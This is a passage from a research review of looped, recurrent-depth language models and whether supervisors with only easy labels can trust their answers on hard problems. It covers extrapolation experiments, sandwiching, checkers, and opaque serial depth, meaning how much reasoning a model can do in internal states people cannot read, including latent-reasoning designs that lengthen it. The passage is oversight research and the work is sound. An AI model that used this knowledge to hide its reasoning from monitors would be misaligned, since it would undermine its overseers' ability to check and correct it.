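None of these language models was limited to easy labels. A language model learns by predicting the next token of text, so every solution posted online acts as a label for the problem above it. Web text contains proofs, competition solutions and research papers as well as school arithmetic. Huginn's training text included scientific writing and code. Ouro's included several hundred billion tokens of math, and its Thinking versions then trained on 3.5 million worked math examples. McLeish and colleagues used math text from the web.

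This makes it very hard to test the third claim with such models. When Ouro solves an olympiad problem with four iterations, it may be extending a procedure from easier problems, or it may be using what it learned from other olympiad solutions. Zhu and colleagues removed the test problems from the training data in the later stages, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because other problems of the same difficulty remain.

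A supervisor would probably start from a pretrained model too, so some exposure to hard problems is realistic. But the proposal is motivated by problems that people can't solve or check, and the web doesn't have reliable solutions to those. A fair test would need a measure of difficulty and a training set with nothing above a known level. This is much easier to arrange with an artificial world than with human writing.

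### Longer chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues built such a world. It has 200 entities and ten relations, giving 2,000 facts of the form "the $r$ of $A$ is $B$". A question names a starting entity and a list of relations, each of which counts as one hop. The model must give the final entity immediately, without writing the intermediate ones. The model is a small transformer with a four-layer block, trained from scratch, so the researchers know exactly how hard its training problems were.

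Training starts with single facts and two-hop questions. Once the model answers 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, the researchers add three-hop questions, and so on until the model stops making progress. A model trained with six iterations got as far as 13 hops, and one trained with eight got to 16. When tested with the same number of iterations, neither could go much further, but with more iterations they reached 17 and 24 hops, respectively.

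This supports the third claim because it shows extrapolation to harder problems through iteration. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers showed no such extrapolation.

The model with eight iterations had also trained on longer questions, which might explain its greater reach. The researchers retrained the models on identical data that stopped at 12 hops. The model trained with six iterations then reached 14 hops, while the one trained with eight reached 19. A third model, which drew a random number of iterations between two and eight for each batch, also reached 19. So a larger training depth helps a model go beyond its training problems, even when the labels are the same. In the main experiments, models trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from extra iterations.

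The labeled problems also had to be hard enough for models to learn to extrapolate. Models that had mastered only two-hop questions didn't extrapolate at all, but began to as training moved on to longer questions. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master questions of up to four hops, then learned to answer 19-hop questions with comparatively little further training. Kohli and colleagues interpret this as evidence that discovering the general rule is the difficult part. This implies that a supervisor needs some minimum labeling ability, since extra iterations would not have helped a model trained by someone who could label only two-hop questions.

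Too many iterations still caused overthinking. The researchers measured the gap between the model's score for the correct entity and its score for the strongest rival. The gap grew with each iteration up to a peak and then shrank steadily. Harder questions had lower peaks, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. Training with random numbers of iterations slowed the decline considerably, but the model trained this way gained nothing beyond about 15 iterations. Recall, which had largely prevented overthinking in the maze networks, didn't solve it here.

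A better stopping rule improved the results. Huginn's rule stops when the predicted probabilities stop changing, and in this task it often stopped too soon, while the probability was still spread over many answers. Kohli and colleagues also required the model to put most of its probability on a few answers. Neither condition needs labels, so a supervisor could use the combined rule on unsolved problems.

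The result is less robust than it looks from the headline numbers. Most of the experiments start training with a block that leaves its state unchanged, which keeps long runs stable. When the same five-iteration model was trained five times from a standard starting point, one run gained nothing from extra iterations, one improved and kept its gains, and three improved by varying amounts but then lost accuracy as the iterations continued. Larger models also didn't consistently extrapolate further relative to the longest questions they had learned.

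An earlier version of the experiment seemed much more successful. Models trained on questions of up to 40 hops did well even at 80. The researchers then replaced a model's internal states on a 60-hop question, one at a time, with states from a different question. Only replacements near the end of the list of relations had much effect on the answer. The last few relations in that world nearly determined the final entity, so the model could ignore most of the chain. The researchers rebuilt the world so that each relation always maps different entities to different entities, which makes the answer depend on the whole chain. The extrapolation then shrank to the figures above.

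A supervisor could easily make the same mistake. Accuracy on longer problems looked excellent, but those problems weren't harder in the way their length suggested. Kohli and colleagues found the shortcut by looking inside the model.

Even the corrected experiment is a favorable case, for much the same reasons that mazes are. Every hop repeats the same operation, and the model has seen every fact it needs. The questions also lack the ambiguity and irrelevant detail of ordinary language. Kohli and colleagues say they don't expect the results to transfer directly to large language models. The jump from 12 hops to 19 is also much smaller than the jump from 32 bits to 512.

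The table below compares the studies. "Not controlled" means the training text contained problems of unknown difficulty, so nobody can tell whether the test problems were harder than the training problems. The largest model has only 3.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Training depth | Test depth | Test problems harder than training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Random, average 32 | 1 to 32, and 64 once | Not controlled | Large gains up to 16 iterations, little from 16 to 32 on multiple-choice tests |
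| Ouro | 8 at first, then 4 | 1 to 8 | Not controlled | Accuracy peaks at 3 to 5 iterations and then falls, while harmful responses keep decreasing |
| Converted TinyLlama | Random, average 4 | 1 to 32 | Not controlled | GSM8K accuracy rises to 38% at 4 iterations and stays there |
| Ouro with STARS | Random, 1 to 16 | 2, 4 and 8 | Not controlled | Average accuracy of 67%, 74% and 66% |
| One-layer block with STARS, four-digit addition | Random, up to 100 | Wide range | No | 100% throughout |
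| Fact chains, up to 12 hops in training | 6 | More than 6 | Yes | Reaches 14 hops |
| Fact chains, up to 12 hops in training | 8 | More than 8 | Yes | Reaches 19 hops |

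## What do easy labels achieve without recurrence?

A supervisor with reliable labels only for easy problems can use them without a looped model. Two methods start from an ordinary pretrained language model. One tunes the model on easy problems and then gives it hard ones. The other uses the easy problems to train a second model, an evaluator, which scores the first model's attempts at hard problems. The case for recurrent depth is weaker if these methods already do well.

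### Tuning a model on easy questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* tests the first method on school science questions (ARC), high school and college science exams (part of MMLU), trivia that requires combining facts (StrategyQA), and GSM8K. In the main experiments, the researchers didn't change the parameters of their model, Llama-2-70b. They put eight or ten solved examples in front of each new question, using either easy or hard examples, and tested only on hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

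$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

Here "easy" and "hard" are the model's accuracies on hard questions after easy and hard examples, respectively, and "unsupervised" is its accuracy on those questions with no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones. Easy examples raise accuracy by eight points and hard examples by ten, so the SGR is 80%.

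Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all four datasets. Tuning the parameters on 160 examples gave similar results, except on GSM8K, where easy examples worked less well. The researchers think that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, since ten high school questions can hardly teach it college physics.

The estimates are less precise than the headline range suggests. If hard examples add only two points of accuracy, a measurement error of one point changes the SGR by 50 percentage points. On ARC, the SGR was 96% with a margin of error of 10 points. On the college questions, the margin was 59 points. On StrategyQA, the SGR was 72% with a margin of 93 points, so easy examples may not have helped at all.

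A high SGR is also a poor measure of how much the model has learned. On GSM8K problems of all levels, the model scored under 5% without examples and 56% with eight examples of mixed difficulty. Much of that gain probably comes from seeing how to set out a solution, which an easy example can show as well as a hard one. The researchers tested whether format alone explains their results by using trivially simple examples on the exam and trivia questions. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format can't be the whole explanation there.

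When the researchers assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave better accuracy on hard questions. On the science exams, easy labels were also the better choice once 10% of them were wrong, assuming hard labels had twice that error rate.

Performance fell as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The human measures of difficulty often differ, although the model's accuracy was generally lower on questions that were harder by each measure. The researchers therefore repeated their tests with several measures.

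### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Sun and colleagues start from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. If so, an evaluator trained on easy problems may stay reliable on problems that the model itself can't dependably solve. Their method has three steps:

1. Tune a language model on written solutions to MATH problems from levels 1 to 3.
2. Train an evaluator on solutions to problems from the same levels, so that it predicts whether each step is correct, whether the final answer is correct, or both.
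3. Use the evaluator's scores on problems from levels 4 and 5, either to choose among many solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

To choose among solutions, they mainly use weighted voting. If solution $i$ ends in answer $a_i$ and receives the score $s_i$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} s_i$$

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36 meters, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The correct answer, 10 meters, had 99 votes. But the evaluator gave low scores to the steps that mixed up the units, so weighted voting selected the correct answer, with a total score of 23.7 compared to 11.3 for 36 meters.

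With the evaluator and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. It scored 24.8% with a single solution and 46.0% with a plain majority vote among 256, though some of the gap between 46.0% and 52.5% may come from the larger number of solutions. Sun and colleagues report that the evaluator's advantage over plain voting was larger on the harder levels. They found a similar benefit in programming, where an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs. The share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems rose from 1% to 3%, or only two more problems.

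The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller on hard problems. The next table shows accuracy in percent for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes one solution per problem. The researchers used two collections of training solutions, one with steps labeled by people and one with steps labeled automatically.

| Step labels | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
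| Human | Tuning on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Human | Tuning, then reinforcement learning on easy questions | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Human | Tuning, then reinforcement learning on all questions with the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| Automatic | Tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Automatic | Tuning, then reinforcement learning on easy questions | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
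| Automatic | Tuning, then reinforcement learning on all questions with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their best overall score, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. However, most of the improvement is on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test has about 262 hard problems, so with automatic labels the full method solved about 42 of them, compared with 39 before reinforcement learning. Another training algorithm also reached 16.0% on hard problems using only easy questions, but fell to 10.7% when the researchers added hard questions scored by the evaluator. The voting results are therefore better evidence for easy-to-hard evaluation than the reinforcement learning results.

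The experiment also used some labels for hard problems indirectly, because the researchers decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. A supervisor without answers to the hard problems could check only the easy levels and might stop at a worse point.

Voting is also limited because an evaluator can only choose among answers the model has produced. For many level 5 problems, none of the sampled solutions was correct.

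### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about tuning. They define difficulty by how language models perform and not by what people find hard. From a public leaderboard, they collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six benchmarks, and fitted a Rasch model, which is a standard tool in educational testing:

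$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty is one unit higher than the ability, the chance is 27%, and if it is two units lower, the chance is 88%. The fitting procedure estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best explain which models got which questions right. When all the models have answered the same questions, the questions that fewer models got right get higher difficulty estimates.

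The researchers split each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty. They tuned a model on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with those of the same model before tuning. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Tuning helped most on bins close to the training bin and less as the gap grew. Sometimes it lowered accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model tuned on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins but much worse on the harder half. On ARC, tuning on any bin barely changed accuracy on the others, while on GSM8K the gains carried over to other bins moderately well in one family of models and hardly at all in another.

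Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. They attribute the different results to measuring difficulty for models rather than people, using ten difficulty levels instead of two or three, and testing on a wider range of benchmarks. The first reason seems the most important. Their difficulty estimates hardly correlate with most human measures. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps, for example, is 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore contain many that models find hard, and a model tuned on it may not have to generalize very far.

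Human difficulty determines which problems people can label, so the earlier experiments chose their training data as a supervisor would have to. If human-easy questions already include many model-hard ones, that helps the supervisor. But a high SGR may then come from this overlap, which may disappear on problems that no person can solve. Kordi and colleagues can't settle this either, since people could supply the answers to all their benchmarks.

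The studies also measure success differently. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions without tuning, 42% after easy tuning and 42.5% after hard tuning. The SGR is 80%, but Kordi and colleagues would record a gain of only two points. They also tested only ordinary tuning, so their results don't contradict the finding that evaluators generalize better. Some of their bins are small, and the smallest benchmark has only 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so individual results there are noisy.

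### More data, or a different kind of training

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the amount and the difficulty of the tuning data, and found that the best difficulty rises as the amount of data grows. With little data, easier examples work better because the model can learn them properly. With more data, easy examples stop helping sooner than hard ones, so adding more easy labels is cheap but has limited benefit.

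They examined the reason with artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty is the number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with two to eight operations, then tuned copies, each on a single difficulty, and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. Tuning on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy problems but reduced it on harder ones. Tuning on too few very hard problems reduced accuracy at every difficulty.

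Liu and colleagues explain this with a bound on the expected loss on test problems. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + G_{\text{gen}} + G_{\text{ext}}$$

The generalization gap $G_{\text{gen}}$ covers new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples. The extrapolation gap $G_{\text{ext}}$ depends on how much the test problems differ from the training problems, and more examples of the same difficulty don't reduce it. If no test problem could have appeared in training, $G_{\text{ext}}$ is as large as the largest possible loss, and the bound is too loose to predict how well the model will do. The model may still extrapolate successfully, but a large supply of easy labels doesn't guarantee it.

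The type of training also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. If boiling water takes ten minutes, chopping vegetables takes five, and cooking them afterwards takes 20, the shortest possible time is 30 minutes, not 35. They measured a problem's complexity by counting its steps and the connections between them, and trained models on 802 problems with a complexity of at most 14.

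Tuning a model to give only the final answer didn't improve its results on harder problems. The other three methods did, and all of them had the model write out its reasoning. Two of them tuned the model on solutions that reached the right answer, written either by a stronger model or by the model itself. The third, reinforcement learning, worked best. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded those with the right answer in the right format, so it needed no labels for individual steps. It used considerably more computation in training.

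These gains seem to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose model got worse after tuning on easy problems even though the training solutions also included written reasoning. The difference may be because their model had already been trained on the task before tuning, so it had more ability to lose.

Another difficulty appeared in the main experiments by Lin and colleagues, which presented the same planning problems as graphs, as code or in ordinary words. Training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with problems in words. One model trained only on graphs just added up all the times when it read a problem in words. The easiest problems to label are often puzzles and programs, while people usually describe their hard problems in words. A small model trained first on graphs and then on problems in words reached 78% accuracy on problems in words, compared with 70% after the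 same number of training steps on words alone. So easy labels in a formal notation can be useful, but they probably can't fully replace labels in the form that the hard problems take.

### What recurrence would have to add

Recurrent depth lets a user apply more computation to a problem without more training or a longer text. An ordinary model can also use more computation by sampling more solutions, but that isn't equivalent to running more iterations. If a problem needs 500 consecutive steps and each attempt can manage only 100, a thousand attempts won't solve it, no matter how good the evaluator is. A longer chain of thought can supply the missing steps, so recurrence has a clear advantage only where the steps are hard for a model to put into words or would take too much computation to write out.

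Ordinary pretrained models have knowledge that the small maze and parity networks lacked. This matters for questions in science or medicine, where extra iterations can't supply a missing fact. Looped language models can have this knowledge too, but they have not shown the same clear extrapolation as the small networks. When a model writes out its solution, an evaluator can also score each step, and a person can read it. In the hallway problem, the evaluator could give a low score to the line that confused the units, which would be much harder if the model had calculated the answer internally.

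None of these five studies tests a model with recurrent depth, so they don't show how their methods compare with recurrence. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same pretraining and the same easy labels, and count all the computation they use, including sampling every solution and running the evaluator. Doubling the number of iterations and doubling the number of solutions both roughly double the computation per answer, so the comparison should measure which improves accuracy more on the hard problems.

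## How could a supervisor tell whether the hard answers are right?

High accuracy on easy problems doesn't guarantee high accuracy on hard ones. In the earlier example, a procedure that gets one step in 1,000 wrong and never repairs its errors scored 97% at 32 steps. If its errors are independent, it would score 14% at 2,000 steps.

A procedure that repairs its errors avoids this decline. Let $e$ be the chance that an iteration puts an error into a correct state, and $r$ the chance that it removes an error already there. Over many iterations, the chance that the state contains an error levels off at

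$$\frac{e}{e + r}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.5$, this is about 0.2%, whether the problem takes 50 steps or 50,000.

Easy problems may not show which kind of procedure a network has learned. The next table adds a procedure that makes fewer errors, only one in 16,000 steps, but never repairs them.

| Steps | One error in 1,000, no repair | One error in 16,000, no repair | One error in 1,000, with repair |
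|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 512 | 60% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 88% | 99.8% |

The careful procedure and the repairing one are equally accurate on 32-step problems, so labels on those problems can't distinguish them. A few hundred labeled 512-step problems probably would.

A supervisor can also look for repair directly by disturbing the state during a run, as Bansal and colleagues did with their maze networks. But surviving a disturbance is limited evidence that a model can repair mistakes. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added noise to the starting states of eight looped language models. Models with recall still worked when the noise was fifty times as large as the starting state, while models without it broke down at four times. However, the models with recall had trained from random starting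 states, so the result mainly shows that the starting state has little effect on them, not that they would fix a mistake made halfway through.

Stability can also keep a model from correcting a wrong answer. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, added random noise to the states of failed runs of TRM, the small puzzle model, and let the runs continue. None recovered at any noise level they tried. According to *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), extra computation is useful only if it corrects errors instead of stabilizing them.

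### Signals from inside the model

A model's confidence, meaning how strongly it prefers its answer to the alternatives, can be informative even on unfamiliar problems. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), models stayed uncertain for more iterations on expressions harder than any in training. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that stayed uncertain for all 30 steps when a multiple-choice question had no correct option. But when that model changed its answer, the new answer was right only 52% of the time.

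Confidence can also become less reliable as iterations continue. Researchers measure this with calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six iterations instead of the four it had trained with, its accuracy at predicting text fell, and its calibration error rose from a low of 0.057 to a final 0.087. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) adapted the same model to choose among listed options and trained it with eight iterations. Its calibration was best after three iterations, and its confidence kept rising after its answers had settled.

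A model's stated confidence can also be too high on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a language model that was rewarded during training for stating its confidence accurately. On one set of questions unlike its training problems, its average confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 52 points.

Shi and colleagues ran TRM on mazes for much longer than usual and kept the answer with the highest halting score, a measure of confidence that the network computes to determine when to stop. In about 6.5% of the mazes, a wrong answer received the highest score even though the correct one had appeared earlier in the same run.

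When the network's state settles, the computation has probably finished. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles. One version solved 59.2% within the usual 16 steps and 87.5% within 512. Its state nearly stopped changing once it reached the solution, and it kept the solution on 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved. In unsolved runs, the state mostly kept changing. For these puzzles, a state that is still changing at step 16 is a good reason to run more steps.

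That pattern describes typical runs, but Shi and colleagues found exceptions in the same kind of model. In one run, another iteration changed the state by only about one part in four million, but the answer was wrong. The maze network from Bansal and colleagues also settled on wrong paths in mazes with loops. The proof about settled answers doesn't help detect these errors, because it shows only that an answer will stay the same.

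Researchers don't agree on when a state has settled. Olszowiec and colleagues count the state at a token as settled if its late changes are less than a quarter the size of its early ones. Huginn's state settled at almost every token by this standard, but at none by the growth-rate measure in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*.

When runs from different starting states give the same answer, that answer doesn't depend on where the network started. Anil and colleagues found that answers were usually correct when runs agreed. *C-voting* (2026) uses random starts and confidence-based voting to improve accuracy after longer runs stop helping.

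But the runs share the same weights, so they can make the same mistakes. If a network has learned to solve mazes by filling in dead ends, a thousand runs from random starts will all leave the same loop in the answer.

Ordinary language models have this problem too. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan sequences of tool use many times and took a majority vote. When one model's vote chose a wrong plan over an available correct one, repeating the sampling led to the same wrong winner in 24 of 25 cases. Generating the plans a different way also led to the same wrong winner in 14 of 15 shared cases. In another model, where the two methods produced more varied plans, this happened in only 5 of 22 cases.

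Agreement is therefore more informative when the runs differ in more than their starting state. Ren and Liu varied their runs by renaming the digits in Sudoku puzzles and using several saved versions of their model. Such changes can still fail to expose a flawed rule. For example, rotating a maze leaves its loops intact, so a rule that fails on loops can fail in every rotated version.

Adaptive stopping uses signals like these to decide when to end a run. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, trained a small probe to do this for Ouro by predicting whether the current answer would stay the same through the fourth and last iteration. Stopping with a perfect probe would therefore give the same answers as the fourth iteration, including the wrong ones.

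Pagadala chose stopping thresholds that should have lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On an unfamiliar set of questions about social situations, the probe stopped early on most questions and accuracy fell by 3.26 points. Ouro's own exit gate kept the loss within the one-point limit on the same questions. Waiting for the answer to stop changing isn't safe either, because Huginn eventually gave the same wrong token for every addition problem.

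### What a checker adds

Shi and colleagues also measured how far these internal signals fall short of an external checker, a program that tests each candidate answer against the puzzle's rules. Without the checker, each method relies on its own scores or on agreement between its answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. Attractor Models solve directly for a fixed point of TRM's update. Tapa is a grid-shading puzzle.

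| Method | Sudoku, with checker | Sudoku, without | Maze, with checker | Maze, without | Tapa, with checker | Tapa, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, run for longer | 98.2 | 98.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 75.4 | 67.7 |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 87.4 | 26.7 | 17.4 |
| Attractor Models | 94.8 | 94.8 | 80.7 | 53.6 | 82.2 | 78.1 |
| TRM with altered inputs | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 86.7 |

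Internal signals were almost as good as a checker on Sudoku, but much worse on several other tests. Some of the difference may arise because the two conditions also used different stopping rules. A supervisor who had seen only the Sudoku results would have trusted these signals too much on mazes. TRM scored 91.6% on mazes with its usual number of steps, and running it for longer without a checker lowered that score.

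A checker can make even an unreliable procedure useful. If independent attempts at a 2,000-step problem each have a 14% chance of success, the probability that at least one of twenty is correct is $1 - 0.86^{20}$, or about 95%, and the checker will identify the correct answer. But the attempts have to differ. Shi and colleagues vary them by changing the input, for example by filling in a guessed cell or restating the puzzle in an equivalent form, and then restarting the network.

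The check also has to cover everything the supervisor wants. Tracing a path through a maze shows that it reaches the exit, but not that it is the shortest path. A learned evaluator, such as the one Sun and colleagues trained on easy math problems, can judge more kinds of answers than a fixed program. But its judgments of hard answers also depend on easy-to-hard generalization, so the supervisor needs separate evidence that they are right.

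### Problems between easy and hard

When answers can't be checked easily, a supervisor can hold out labeled problems of intermediate difficulty and test how far the model's accuracy extends. Gan and colleagues did this with puzzles about liars. In one example, Omar is honest, Bert vouches for Omar, Ben calls Bert a liar, and the model has to say whether Ben is telling the truth. The training chains had up to eight steps. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, the looped model was right 72.6% of the time, while an ordinary model with three times as many parameters scored 50%, which is chance. Each added statement requires another inference of the same kind, so these results are relevant to still longer chains. The looped model extrapolated beyond its training, but it made too many errors for a supervisor to rely on its answers.

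A ladder of problems like this supports extrapolation only if the problems keep getting harder in the same way. Suppose the intermediate problems are clear contracts of 5, 10 and 20 pages, and the target is a 40-page contract with conflicting terms. Success on the shorter contracts suggests that the model can keep track of more pages, but doesn't show that it can decide which term should prevail. The same problem can arise in formal tasks. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, networks that could follow longer paths in graphs of a familiar size failed completely on larger graphs.

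Human difficulty ratings for Sudoku and math problems, like those for chess puzzles, may not reflect how much computation a model needs. The Sudoku puzzles that TRM never solved in Krishna and colleagues' experiment had, if anything, slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others. Olszowiec and colleagues found that looped language models behaved almost identically on the easiest and hardest of five levels of math problems, with the share of settled tokens changing by less than three percentage points.

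### Letting experts grade the supervisors

People can't label intermediate problems beyond human ability, but researchers can imitate the situation with supervisors who know less than the model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe such a design, called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. It works as follows:

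1. Researchers choose a task where the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without any expert help, including expert writing.
3. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Experts then grade the results, and the researchers use any failures to improve the method before trying again.

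The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly the first time, because no experts will be available to grade superhuman work.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could only chat with a fixed model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered 100 exam questions from MMLU or 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. With the model's help, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results cover only four participants per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model without its help.

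Researchers could test recurrent depth in the same way. The non-experts would label only problems they could solve, choose the number of iterations and a stopping rule, and mark the hard answers they were willing to use. The experts would count how many of those answers were wrong. This would test the non-experts' decisions as well as the network, and show whether a signal that looks convincing fails on harder problems. It couldn't test the method on problems that no expert can judge.

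### Research tasks without crisp answers

Some tasks have no answer key at any level of difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* follows Leike in calling a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy otherwise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, which it describes as common in AI safety research.

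One way to train a model for such a task is to use a related task that people can supervise. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A model might learn a lot about honesty from the proxy. But if the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, a model can predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment. To measure directly whether the skill has carried over, someone would have to be able to judge the experiment.

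The paper's argument applies to recurrent depth, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Extra iterations might make a model better at predicting the evaluations, including harder ones, without making it better at designing experiments. Testing the model on progressively harder prediction problems would not reveal this, because none of them would test experiment design.

Combining several results doesn't necessarily help. In the paper's example, ten research papers each suggest that a new AI system is safe. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, treating them as independent evidence produces far too much confidence. Treating ten runs of one network as independent evidence has the same problem.

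Training only on labeled easy questions avoids rewarding a model for answers to hard questions that are convincing but not correct. But a supervisor who generates fifty answers to a hard question and picks the most convincing one brings back part of that problem.

The paper suggests testing on tasks that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching, and on completed research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. Both provide known answers to difficult, realistic questions. A supervisor would still have to argue that new research resembles the completed projects closely enough for the test results to apply.

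### Hard to solve but easy to check

A defender of recurrent depth can reply that many valuable problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Formal proofs are the best example, because a proof checker can verify every step mechanically, no matter how the network found the proof or how many iterations it took. Accumulated errors may waste computation, but the checker will reject any invalid proof that results.

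But people can already supervise these problems directly. If a program can check a hard proof, people can also use it to reward a model for hard proofs during training, so nobody has to rely on generalization from easy labels. Recurrent depth could still help, since a model that never finds a hard proof gets no reward, and extra iterations might produce the first successes. Recurrence would then be a better way to search for answers, but the original proposal was meant for problems whose answers people can't judge.

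A proof checker also verifies only the statement it is given. Someone still has to decide whether a formal statement about a program captures what the program's users need, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass the check.

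## How much unreadable reasoning does recurrence add?

When no program can check an answer, a supervisor may still be able to read the model's reasoning. Recurrence lets a model do more reasoning in internal states that people can't read. Opaque serial depth measures the longest possible stretch of this unreadable computation.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a layer, so they measure a model's depth by breaking it down into a circuit of simple operations instead of counting layers. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has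 a depth of only three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$.

Their small worked example is a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output:

1. In the first middle layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4.
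3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. This is an upper bound, because a cleverer circuit might compute the same function with fewer steps. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, which is usually too hard to find. (Without a limit on size, a gigantic table of answers would make any function look shallow.)

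To turn this into opaque serial depth, the researchers mark the points that people can read and find the longest path that doesn't pass through one. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a readable point, so the path covers only one pass through the layers. The path gets slightly longer as the text grows, because the model adds up information from all the earlier tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight steps. The next table gives the bounds at each model's maximum text length.

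| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These numbers limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do out of sight. They don't show that it does any.

Each iteration a looped model runs before producing a token adds more unreadable computation. With $m$ iterations, a signal in Huginn passes through $4m + 4$ layers, or 8 with one iteration, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64. At 32 iterations, Huginn is more than twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

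Other designs can add much more unreadable reasoning. Coconut replaces written tokens with hidden states, so 1,000 of these steps make the unreadable path about 1,000 times as long as a single pass. If a model could save unreadable memories and build on them in later conversations, the path would have no fixed limit.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user's judgment. They suggest asking whether someone could use the information at a given point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training mainly pushed that information to resemble human language.

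Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule. Outputs count as readable only if they meet three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
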